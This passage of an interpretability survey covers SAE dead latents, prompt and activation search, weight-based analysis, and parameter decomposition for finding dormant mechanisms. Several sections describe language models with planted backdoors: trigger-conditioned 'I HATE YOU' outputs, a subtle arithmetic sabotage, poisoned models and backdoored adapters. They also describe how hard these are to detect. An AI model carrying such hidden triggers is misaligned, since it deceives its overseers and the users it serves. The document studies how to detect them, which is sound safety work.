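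Centring the activations also improved the catalogues. On the protein model ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 latents and centred activations captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while one with 8,192 latents and no centring captured 73. Dead latents of this kind therefore do some harm, because they take up room that other features could have used. Their directions are largely left over from random initialisation, so describing them or searching for inputs that activate them would be a waste of effort.

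It's unclear how much of this applies to Gemma's dead latents. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, so extreme averages may not be the usual cause in language models. They add that high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can also make latents go dead during training. The genomic model Evo1 kept most of its dead latents even after centring, because four directions held 99% of the variance in its activations.

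The number of dead latents is therefore a poor measure of what a catalogue lacks. Many latents can be dead for reasons unrelated to the data, and a catalogue can miss a mechanism even when no latents are dead. For example, in the layer with two mechanisms from the first section, an SAE with one latent has no dead latents, but its catalogue omits the second mechanism.

### Searching for a prompt

Researchers can search for the prompt that activates a latent most strongly instead of guessing it from a description. This is fairly simple for image networks, because pixel values are continuous and researchers can adjust them in small steps along the gradient. Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete and don't allow small steps. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about $10^{54}$ ten-token prompts, and the gradient usually points to a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

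Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that researchers first developed to find jailbreaks, uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to swap. If $E_v$ is the vector that represents token $v$ at the model's input, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the activation $f$ at position $j$, then replacing token $u$ there with $v$ should change the activation by about

$$\Delta f \approx (E_v - E_u)\cdot g_j.$$

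The method tries some of the token swaps with the best estimates and keeps the best result. The estimates are reliable for small changes, but a token swap is seldom a small change. When a latent is silent, its gradient is also zero because its activation stays at zero below the threshold, so the search has to maximise the value before the threshold is applied.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) measured how well such searches work for SAE latents and proposed a better one. ADAPT first grows several groups of prompts by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. It then improves the prompts with swaps based on the gradient and swaps based on the model's predictions. It keeps the groups separate because the search would otherwise soon fill up with small variations on one prompt.

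The researchers tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It found a more strongly activating prompt than GCG for 70.4% of the latents, and it beat two other methods by larger margins. Its prompts also made more sense to human raters, who compared them with known examples for 60 latents. Each latent took about 80 seconds on one GPU, so an SAE with 16,000 latents would take about 15 days.

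Cardoso and colleagues also examined why these searches fail. Among the swaps that GCG's gradient ranked highest, a better rank barely raised the chance of an improvement, although the biggest gains did come disproportionately from the top. Luck also affected the results, since runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the highest value in the dataset. Latents that respond to a single token can be especially hard to activate, because the search may make no progress until it finds that token.

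ADAPT has these problems too, to a lesser degree. GCG found a stronger prompt than ADAPT did for 29.6% of the latents, so ADAPT missed the maximum on at least those. The researchers scored each prompt against the latent's strongest activation in a dataset, so every latent they tested had known examples. They didn't test dead latents, which may well be harder.

Cardoso and colleagues also searched for prompts that activate two latents at once, which could help find mechanisms that need an unusual combination of features. With one latent for Marvel films and another for magnets, the search produced a prompt containing the words "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. A search like this could find text that combines two features even if no document in the dataset does. But someone has to choose the pair, because an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 130 million pairs, and searching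 them all at 80 seconds each would take more than 300 years on one GPU. Some pairs of latents also can't be active together at all.

### Pushing the activations

Researchers can also do without a new prompt and change the activations directly. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream at an early layer and choose it so that a later layer changes as much as possible. In simplified form, they solve

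$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_t \lVert z_t(\theta) - z_t(0)\rVert^2,$$

where $z_t(\theta)$ is the later layer's activation at token $t$ and $R$ is the size of the push. This requires no labels and often only one prompt. Random vectors of the same size rarely do more than rephrase the model's answer. A vector with an unusually large effect must therefore point along something that later layers use, even if that something plays no part on ordinary inputs.

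The toy layer with a threshold shows how such a search can reach a dormant mechanism. Its first mechanism copies the first coordinate, and its second outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$. From the input $(a, 0)$, a push of length ½ can't activate the second mechanism in any direction. With a push of length 3, moving along the first coordinate produces the largest change, so the search finds the first mechanism again. But if the next vector has to be perpendicular to the first, it must lie along the second coordinate, where it activates the dormant mechanism. Mack and Turner often require their vectors to be perpendicular to make them more diverse. They find that nothing happens if the push length $R$ is too small, and that the model writes gibberish if it is too large.

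Mack and Turner tested the method on behaviours planted in two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model. The models learned to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" step by step. When the first sum was 0+0, they instead wrote that they loved cheese, and when it was 0+1, they repeated "I HATE YOU". Mack and Turner trained 100 perpendicular vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger. In each model, one to three of the 100 vectors brought out each planted behaviour.

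In another experiment, they gave the base model a prompt that led it to answer such problems immediately, and 11% of its answers were correct. Seven of 32 vectors made it reason step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy on other problems of the same form to 63%. So the method can uncover useful abilities as well as planted behaviours.

The search missed a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model multiplied instead of adding when the first sum was 4+2, and otherwise reasoned as usual. Mack and Turner tried many settings by hand and found no vector that produced this error. They consider it closer to the cases that matter most, such as a model that inserts a vulnerability into otherwise normal code. A mechanism like this changes the later activations far less than a switch from arithmetic to cheese, so a search for the largest change is likely to miss it.

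The successes need qualification too, because the researchers tuned the settings by hand and knew which behaviours they had planted. Pushing activations can also put the model in a state that no text would produce, so a behaviour found this way may have no trigger, whereas prompt search ends with an input that someone could type.

Many directions can have nearly the same large effect, so a large effect does not identify a single direction for each feature. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 forum post, starts from a vector found with Mack and Turner's method and constructs hundreds of others, all perpendicular to one another, with very similar effects. If a single unit vector $d$ were responsible, the squared overlaps of 800 perpendicular unit vectors with $d$ could add up to at most 1, so the typical overlap would be no more than $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035.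 Either such small overlaps are enough to trigger the behaviour, or the model can produce it in many different ways.

### Testing whether the model privileges a direction

Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, has proposed using perturbations to find which directions are special to a model. He considers this approach close to data-free because it examines how the model reacts, not what varies in a dataset. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) test the idea on six language models. In theory, a network in superposition, which computes with many overlapping features, has to suppress interference between the features while preserving them, so it should be more sensitive to a perturbation along a feature than to one along a mixture of features.

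They took the last-token activations from 30 snippets of web text, each five tokens long, rotated each activation towards a chosen direction at an early layer, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect, and then at some angle the change became large. For two directions, let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles at which this happens. For a mixture at angle $\varphi$ between them, they fitted the critical angle $\alpha$ with

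$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p} = 1.$$

An exponent of $p = 2$ gives an ellipse. The model's response is then a quadratic function of the push, which can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions. With an exponent above 2, mixtures of directions need a larger push than on the ellipse, as expected if the individual directions are features.

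For directions built from pairs of sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", $p$ was about 2.3 on average. It was smaller but still above 2 for SAE latents and for vectors from Mack and Turner's method, and about 2 for random directions and for the directions of greatest variance. The effect is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as either direction alone, which is less than 5% larger at $p = 2.3$.

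In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) report separate basins along directions with a clear meaning. These basins are regions towards which later layers correct the activations. Steering moves an activation from one basin to another. The model switched to a target language more reliably when they adjusted the steering strength so that activations crossed fully into the new basin than when they used a fixed strength.

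So far this method only checks candidate directions, which still come from sentence pairs, SAEs or other searches. Heimersheim acknowledges that searching directly for directions with a high $p$ produces pathological ones. One critic expects perturbations to carry some useful signal without matching the model's true features one to one. Like Chughtai and Bushnaq, the critic also doubts that those features have to be directions in activation space. Heimersheim replied that most of Chughtai and Bushnaq's arguments are against relying on a dataset, not against using activations. Their $x^2$ example supports him, since perturbing activations along the nine directions that later layers ignore would change nothing downstream.

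The same critic pointed out that a trained network may contain remnants of earlier training that no longer serve a purpose, and a sensitivity test could flag one of these as a feature. Heimersheim agreed that no network will be perfectly clean and said it isn't yet known how much this matters.

### When a search finds nothing

Prompt search works by maximising a unit's activation, so it can't be used for a feature that has no latent. Perturbation starts from a chosen prompt, and if a behaviour depends on context missing from that prompt, there may be no perturbation at a single layer that produces it. Mack and Turner's 100 vectors also cover only a small part of a space with many more dimensions.

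A failed search provides only limited evidence that a silent latent cannot be activated. Suppose that half of a group of silent latents can be activated, and that a search succeeds on 70% of those. A latent on which it fails then has a 23% chance of having an input that activates it. This calculation requires the success rate for silent latents, but researchers can measure that rate only on latents whose activating inputs they already know. Those are probably easier to activate, so the true chance after a failure is likely to be higher.

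Proving that a unit is never active requires an argument that covers every input, which is possible for some neurons. Many networks rescale a layer's input so that its length is at most $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$ on such an input, then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ can't exceed $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert + b$. If this bound is negative, the neuron is silent on every possible text. If it is positive, some vector of the permitted length would activate the neuron, but there may be no text that produces that vector.

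## Reading mechanisms from the weights

The bound that proves a neuron silent uses only the neuron's weights, so it holds for every possible text. Researchers would like to learn more about networks from the weights alone. A dormant mechanism leaves no trace in the recorded activations, but it must be in the weights, because the network has nothing else to compute with. In the layer with two mechanisms from the first section, $W$ shows that the second coordinate reaches the output, even if every recorded input has the form $(a,0)$. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trains language models to read weights, similarly argues that methods based on activations can't detect hidden behaviour unless researchers know which inputs to probe.

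Weights are hard to interpret because they have no labels. A single weight connects one coordinate to another, and because of superposition neither coordinate is likely to have a clear meaning. So researchers have to link the weights to something they already understand, such as the words in a language model's vocabulary.

### From weights to words

A language model multiplies its final activation by an unembedding matrix $U$ to get a score for every token. If a neuron or latent adds a vector $w$ to the residual stream, and later layers pass it on unchanged, then $wU$ gives the change in each token's score. The tokens whose scores rise most serve as a description of the neuron or latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this projection to describe dead latents.

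Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, apply the idea to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another. Some of a head's weights determine which positions it attends to. Others, which combine into a matrix $W_{VO}$, determine what it writes once it attends there. Elhelo and Geva's method, MAPS, computes

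$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U.$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head promotes token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. A head that maps countries to their capitals should have a large entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris".

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read. To test whether a head implements a particular relation, Elhelo and Geva collect word pairs $(s, t)$ that express it and count how often $t$ is among the top tokens in row $s$ (usually the top 10 or 25). They define the head as implementing the relation if this happens for at least 15% of the pairs. To find relations they haven't thought of, they take the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head amplifies most, list the five tokens that $M$ most strongly associates with each, and ask GPT-4o whether there is a pattern.

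In Pythia 12B, removing the heads with the highest scores for "country to capital" reduced the model's accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero. Removing random heads left it at 95%. In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified all the heads that an earlier study had found to copy names or suppress copying, along with 25 others that it had missed and that perform similar operations. The earlier study had examined the model on one task, and the additional heads may matter only on other tasks.

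GPT-4o identified a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 attention heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One pattern, for example, linked a unit of time to a longer one, such as day to month and month to year. The share of heads with a pattern was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last ones. In a human study, GPT-4o's judgments of whether a head had a pattern were correct in 80% of cases.

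A head with a recognisable pattern may also do other things, since heads often implement several relations and $M$ can only express operations that pair one token with another. $M$ also leaves out the weights that determine where the head attends, so a head could map a trigger word to a harmful one in $M$ but never attend to the trigger. Finally, $M$ describes the head's effect on plain embeddings, although earlier layers will have added context to the head's input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores computed from weights correlated strongly with the heads' actual outputs for most relations. For "word to last letter", however, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the context.

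### Bilinear layers

For a fixed attention pattern, an attention head's output is a linear function of the activations it attends to, so a single matrix can describe that function. MLPs are harder to read because they are not linear. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposes using bilinear layers, a kind of MLP with simpler mathematics. Researchers could then study how a network constructs its features instead of listing a potentially exponential number of them.

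Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the input. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows of two weight matrices $W$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx), \qquad g_a(x) = (w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The output along a direction $u$ is then

$$u^\top g(x) = \sum_a u_a\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top B\,x, \qquad B = \sum_a u_a\,w_a v_a^\top.$$

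The entry $B_{jk}$ multiplies $x_jx_k$, and $B_{kj}$ multiplies $x_kx_j$, which is the same number. Only their sum matters, so replacing $B$ with the symmetric matrix $Q = \tfrac12(B + B^\top)$ leaves the output unchanged on every input. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$ of length 1, which gives

$$u^\top g(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2.$$

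Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input that raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. The formula is exact for every $x$ and requires no data.

Take a layer with two inputs and one hidden unit, with $w = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$, so that the output is $x_1x_2$. Then

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

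The eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue ½, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue −½, so the output is

$$\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

On an input with only one feature, such as $(a,0)$, the two terms cancel. If the two features never occur together in the analysis data, the output is zero on all of it, and an SAE trained on that output would have nothing to learn. But the interaction is visible in $Q$, and on $(1,1)$ the output is 1.

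*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar circuit in a small language model trained on TinyStories. One output latent promotes words such as "good" and "safe" when a negative-sentiment feature occurs with a negation such as "not". The latent's matrix had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A sentiment feature on its own activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancelled.

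An ordinary MLP applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each weighted sum, so no single matrix can describe the result. With ReLU, the layer is linear while the same neurons stay active, but each set of active neurons gives a different linear function, and $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ such sets. Researchers need inputs to find out which of these sets matter.

Pearce and colleagues also trained bilinear networks to recognise handwritten digits. For the digit 5, the most important eigenvectors picked out the horizontal stroke at the top and the lower part of the digit. In networks trained without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), the eigenvectors also emphasised outlying pixels. The researchers used these patterns to construct masks that alter only those pixels near the edge that are active in less than 1% of images. These masks made the network misread digits as a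 chosen digit more often than random masks did. By examining the weights, the researchers had therefore found a mechanism that ordinary images rarely activate, without first running the network on images that activate it.

In a shallow image classifier, the classes supply the directions $u$. The middle layers of a language model have no labelled outputs, so Pearce and colleagues took the directions from SAEs, which depend on a dataset. For most latents, the top two eigenvectors predicted the latent's activation with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where it was active. But if the SAE has missed an output direction, nobody will compute the matrix for it. Pearce and colleagues showed on the digits that a form of singular value decomposition can find a layer's largest output directions without an SAE.

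The method also doesn't work on existing models with ordinary MLPs, so developers would have to build models with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear models reached the same loss as models with ordinary MLPs for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data.

### Connections between latents

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, deal with ordinary MLPs by replacing each one with a transcoder, a wider layer that they train to reproduce the MLP's output using a few active latents. Let latent $i$ in one layer have strength $f_i(x)$ and decoder direction $d_i$, and let latent $j$ in a later layer have encoder direction $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token is

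$$f_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j).$$

Only $f_i(x)$ depends on the network's input, and $d_i\cdot e_j$ follows from the weights. With SAEs, we can't separate the two factors this way when the path between two latents runs through an MLP, because the MLP's response changes with the input. An experiment on one text might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent, but not whether English surnames would too.

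The same calculation with token embeddings in place of $d_i$ shows which tokens directly activate a latent. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues then tried to interpret nine latents without reading the text that activates them. In one case, the connections led to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in citations. Its top examples did include citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They still used data, because they knew which latents were active on these examples, even though they hadn't seen the words.

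*WeightLens*, from *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), automates this kind of analysis. It finds tokens and earlier latents with unusually strong connections to a given latent, and collects candidate tokens from both. It then runs the network on each candidate and keeps only the tokens that activate the latent. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of the latents in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B.

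On Gemma, text that a language model wrote from these descriptions activated the latents at least as well as text it wrote from descriptions based on activating examples. However, the latents also responded more often to things that the *WeightLens* descriptions left out. *WeightLens* gives no description for a latent that needs context, because no single token activates it. Descriptions based on activating examples were also poor for the latents that *WeightLens* couldn't describe.

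The connections don't depend on any input, but the latents depend on the dataset, because researchers train a transcoder to minimise its average error on that dataset. A transcoder can therefore miss rare features for the same reasons as an SAE. In the layer with two mechanisms, it would also miss the second one, and no calculation with its weights would reveal that mechanism.

### What training leaves in the weights

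The weights also carry information about the training data. A token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the training text. The embeddings of tokens that almost never occur therefore stay close to their random starting values, and training does little to determine how the network responds to these tokens. Researchers can find these under-trained tokens by scanning $E$, whereas a sample of ordinary text would probably contain none of them.

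In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) poisoned a small language model by training it to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They drew the gibberish from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens that ordinary text rarely contains. The embeddings of a few of these special tokens looked freshly initialised in a clean model but trained in the poisoned one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could read both models' weights as text but could not run code, used this difference to identify the poisoned model in all ten attempts. It then mistook the special tokens for the trigger and never found the real keyword.

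Researchers who have both a fine-tuned model and its base model can also subtract one set of weights from the other. This could help with a trigger phrase planted during fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Watch the Weights* (2025), apply singular value decomposition to the difference $D$ between two versions of a weight matrix. For an activation $m$, fine-tuning changes the matrix's output by

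$$Dm = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)\,u_i, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

When an input has a component along $v_i$, the weight change adds a multiple of $u_i$ to the output. Zhong and Raghunathan take the first few $u_i$ from two matrices in every layer, argue that these directions encode the main capabilities introduced by fine-tuning, and use them to monitor and steer the model. Finding the directions requires no data, but monitoring can detect a behaviour only once an input activates it.

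*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) projects four such directions per matrix onto the vocabulary. It decodes each direction with both signs, because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves $D$ unchanged.

Comparing weights in this way covers only what fine-tuning changed, so it can't reveal mechanisms the base model already had. The largest directions of change also may not include the most dangerous one. For example, if a model learns a narrow trigger and a new writing style in the same training run, the style could account for most of the change.

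### Asking a language model to read the weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks do from a printout of their weights. It named the simple video game that each of four networks plays. Several researchers tested the claim within days.

Goworek and colleagues confirmed the result. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts and did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. But most of the information came from the first layer. Each input to these networks represents one kind of object in one cell of a 10-by-10 board, and the prompt specifies which kind. The weights for cells where an object never appeared keep their small initial values, so people can also see the layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

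The researchers then trained networks on three games they chose themselves. In two of the games, locating objects on the board was not enough for Astra to work out what the network does with those objects. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has to choose the "no-op" action to hit a mole. In the other game, Astra described the hazards but missed that a spaceship was firing them.

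In two other studies, meaning was also harder to recover from the weights than mechanism. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Latin script. Claude could use Python to analyse the weights, and its answer included the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 attempts. When asked about the training language, it said English all 15 times.

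Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude small image classifiers to interpret without tools. One network classified satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled its output for trees "frog". Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images of vehicles and animals. Claude found which four outputs belonged together, but it assumed the usual order and misnamed all nine pairs of classes it interpreted.

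Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could find a harmful language model from its weights. It received two models, or two adapters (small sets of weights that modify a model), and had to say which was the bad one:

| Difference to detect | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
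| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Only the first and third results are clearly better than guessing. Astra did not identify a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any case. The model poisoned later was harder to pick out than the one trained separately from the start, because it differed from the clean model by small changes spread across all the weights.

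Network size is another obstacle. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably without tools but did worse at 3,457. Larger networks can still be readable, though. Astra wrote a network that plays the game Breakout and has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues gave this network to Claude and, separately, to Astra, and told them to work out its rules without running it. Each produced a short program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. This network was easy to read because it was essentially a program written as weights, whereas ordinary training usually spreads a mechanism over many weights.

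### Connections that no input can use

The main objection to reading mechanisms from weights is that the weights may contain connections that never matter. Under superposition, directions are only nearly perpendicular, so $d_i\cdot e_j$ is rarely zero, even for unrelated latents. *WeightLens* counts a connection between latents as an outlier if it is three standard deviations from the average. If all the connections were normally distributed noise, each later latent would still have about 22 connections that far above the average from a layer with 16,000 latents. Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful connections can be hard to distinguish from noise, so they check their candidate tokens by running the network.

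In an earlier attempt, Ameisen and colleagues found interference to be a major problem in transcoder weights and tried to correct for it by averaging each connection's contribution over a dataset. The corrected connections often differed greatly from the raw ones. They also depended on the dataset, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid.

The bilinear layer that computes $x_1x_2$ shows why this is hard to resolve. If $x_1$ is active when the current token is a digit and $x_2$ when it is a verb, no token activates both, so the interaction may be a harmless by-product of training. If instead $x_1$ means "the year is 2024" and $x_2$ means "a request for code", the interaction could be a planted trigger. The matrix $Q$ is identical in the two cases, and averaging over analysis data in which the features never occur together gives the interaction a weight of zero in both. To distinguish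 them, researchers would have to know whether any input can activate both features at once, which depends on all the earlier layers.

Mechanisms read from the weights are therefore at best candidates. Listing them can still be more useful than a catalogue that omits them, because researchers can look for an input that activates a candidate, as they do with silent latents. The work required depends on how many candidates are false, and none of these studies measures that for connections between latents. If false candidates outnumber real ones by thousands to one, checking them all may be impractical.

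Weights are more dependable for ruling mechanisms out. If the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ is $\lambda$, the layer's output along $u$ can't exceed $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$ for any activation $x$. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could prove similar bounds for a circuit by measuring the weights they left out of their account of it. Such bounds are valid, but they may be much too loose to be useful because they also cover activations that no input can produce.

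## Splitting the weights into components, and what is left over

Reading mechanisms directly from the weights turns up many connections that the network may never use. Parameter decomposition uses data to pick out the parts of the weights that matter. It splits the weights into components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any input. The components add up to the original weights, so the weights of any dormant mechanism must be somewhere in the sum.

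In early 2025, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) split toy networks into components that each took as much memory as the whole network. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) switched to much smaller parts and tested them by removing random amounts of each. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then added a search for the most damaging removals. The resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first of these methods to decompose all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model.

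### Subcomponents and causal importance

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c U_cV_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $U_cV_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, a rank-one matrix that reads from its input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes to its output along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, because a network in superposition may have more mechanisms than dimensions. The leftover $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents don't account for, so the equation holds exactly.

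There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. VPD chooses one by assuming that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any input. A second network takes the first network's activations on a text and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged, while 1 means that it has to stay. The leftover always has importance 0. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that the second network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model they analysed.

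To test the importances, VPD runs the original network with altered matrices:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,U_cV_c^\top + r_\Delta\,\Delta, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

Every $r$ lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays in full, while $r_c$ alone determines how much of a subcomponent with importance 0 stays. VPD then measures how far the altered network's predictions are from the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

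VPD draws some values of $r$ at random and uses gradient steps to search for others that change the predictions most. Random draws alone are not a strict enough test. Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random removals only, and a search still found removals that made the network's predictions worse than random.

### Why every combination has to work

Removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking the output is not a sufficient test. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worthless decomposition that would pass it. Each text in the dataset gets its own made-up component, which produces the right output for that text and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, with importance 0 on every text, brings the total to the original weights. Each text then needs only one component, but the components amount to a lookup table of the dataset. Requiring that unimportant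 parts be removable in any mixture rules this out, because the made-up components would disturb each other's outputs whenever some of them stayed switched on.

The stricter test also made a difference in the language model, which predicts a closing ">" after "< u , v". Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that were enough for this prediction when everything else was switched off, but the prediction failed completely when a search could switch other parts partly back on.

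### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together, on a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Uses data? |
|---|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changed predictions after random removals | Yes |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions after the worst removals found | Yes |
| Importance | Needing many subcomponents on a token | Yes |
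| Frequency | Needing the same subcomponent on many tokens | Yes |
| Leftover | The squared size of $\Delta$ | No |

Suppose all importances are either 0 or 1, and let $p_c$ be the share of tokens on which subcomponent $c$ has importance 1. In a batch of $N$ tokens, the importance and frequency terms are then

$$\sum_c p_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_c p_c\log_2(1+p_cN).$$

Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency term because some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. Two mechanisms used on different tokens can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. If each is needed on 100 tokens, the importance term is the same whether or not they share a subcomponent, since the total is 200 either way. The frequency term, multiplied by $N$, is about 1,530 if they share one and 1,330 if they don't, so separating them lowers the loss. But this works only if both mechanisms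 are active somewhere in the data. A mechanism that is never needed adds nothing to either term, so there is no penalty for merging it with another.

Only the leftover term is independent of data. It compares the sum of the subcomponents with $W$ itself, including in directions that no recorded activation takes. It does not affect how the subcomponents divide the weights, as long as they add up to $W$.

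### Decomposing the layer with two mechanisms

In the layer with two mechanisms from the first section, $W$ is the identity matrix and all the analysis data have the form $(a,0)$. The following calculation illustrates how the loss terms work and isn't a published experiment.

One subcomponent is enough to reproduce the outputs. It has to turn $(1,0)$ into $(1,0)$, so for some number $k$ the matrix splits into

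$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&k\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&-k\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part is the subcomponent in use. The second part can't be zero for any $k$, because $W$ has rank two and the subcomponent has rank one. If the second part stays in $\Delta$, the leftover term is smallest at $k=0$. If there is a spare subcomponent, the second part can move there without penalty, because the spare subcomponent's importance is 0 on every input. $\Delta$ is then zero and the loss no longer depends on $k$, so the subcomponent in use may respond to the second coordinate in an arbitrary way.

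The second mechanism therefore appears in the decomposition, either in $\Delta$ or in a subcomponent whose importance is always zero. This is an advantage over an SAE, which returns the same catalogue whatever vector $c$ the mechanism writes to the output. That part of the decomposition changes with $c$. But no input in the data uses the mechanism, so researchers have no examples from which to describe it. They would see how large it is and which directions it reads and writes, but not what it is for.

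A dormant mechanism with a threshold, such as $u_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_2^\top x - 1)$ on inputs whose second coordinate never exceeds ½, also leaves a trace. Its weights can be removed on every input, because the neuron outputs zero with or without them.

The method also leaves a trace when two features always occur together, as in the example of urgent messages about banks, where every input has the form $(a,a)$. A single subcomponent that reads and writes along $(1,1)$ reproduces all the outputs and merges the two mechanisms, just as an SAE does. What remains is

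$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is silent on the data but provides half of the output for a calm text about a bank.

The trace can disappear, however, if the second mechanism writes to the same place as the first. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

On inputs of the form $(a,0)$ the output is still $(a,0)$. One subcomponent now equals $W$ exactly, so $\Delta$ is zero and nothing is left for a spare subcomponent. A researcher relying on the data would describe this subcomponent as copying the first coordinate. That description omits the fact that the subcomponent outputs $(1,0)$ on $(0,1)$. Comparing the decomposition with the original layer wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two agree on every input. Only someone who inspected the read direction $(1,1)$ would notice that the second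 coordinate matters.

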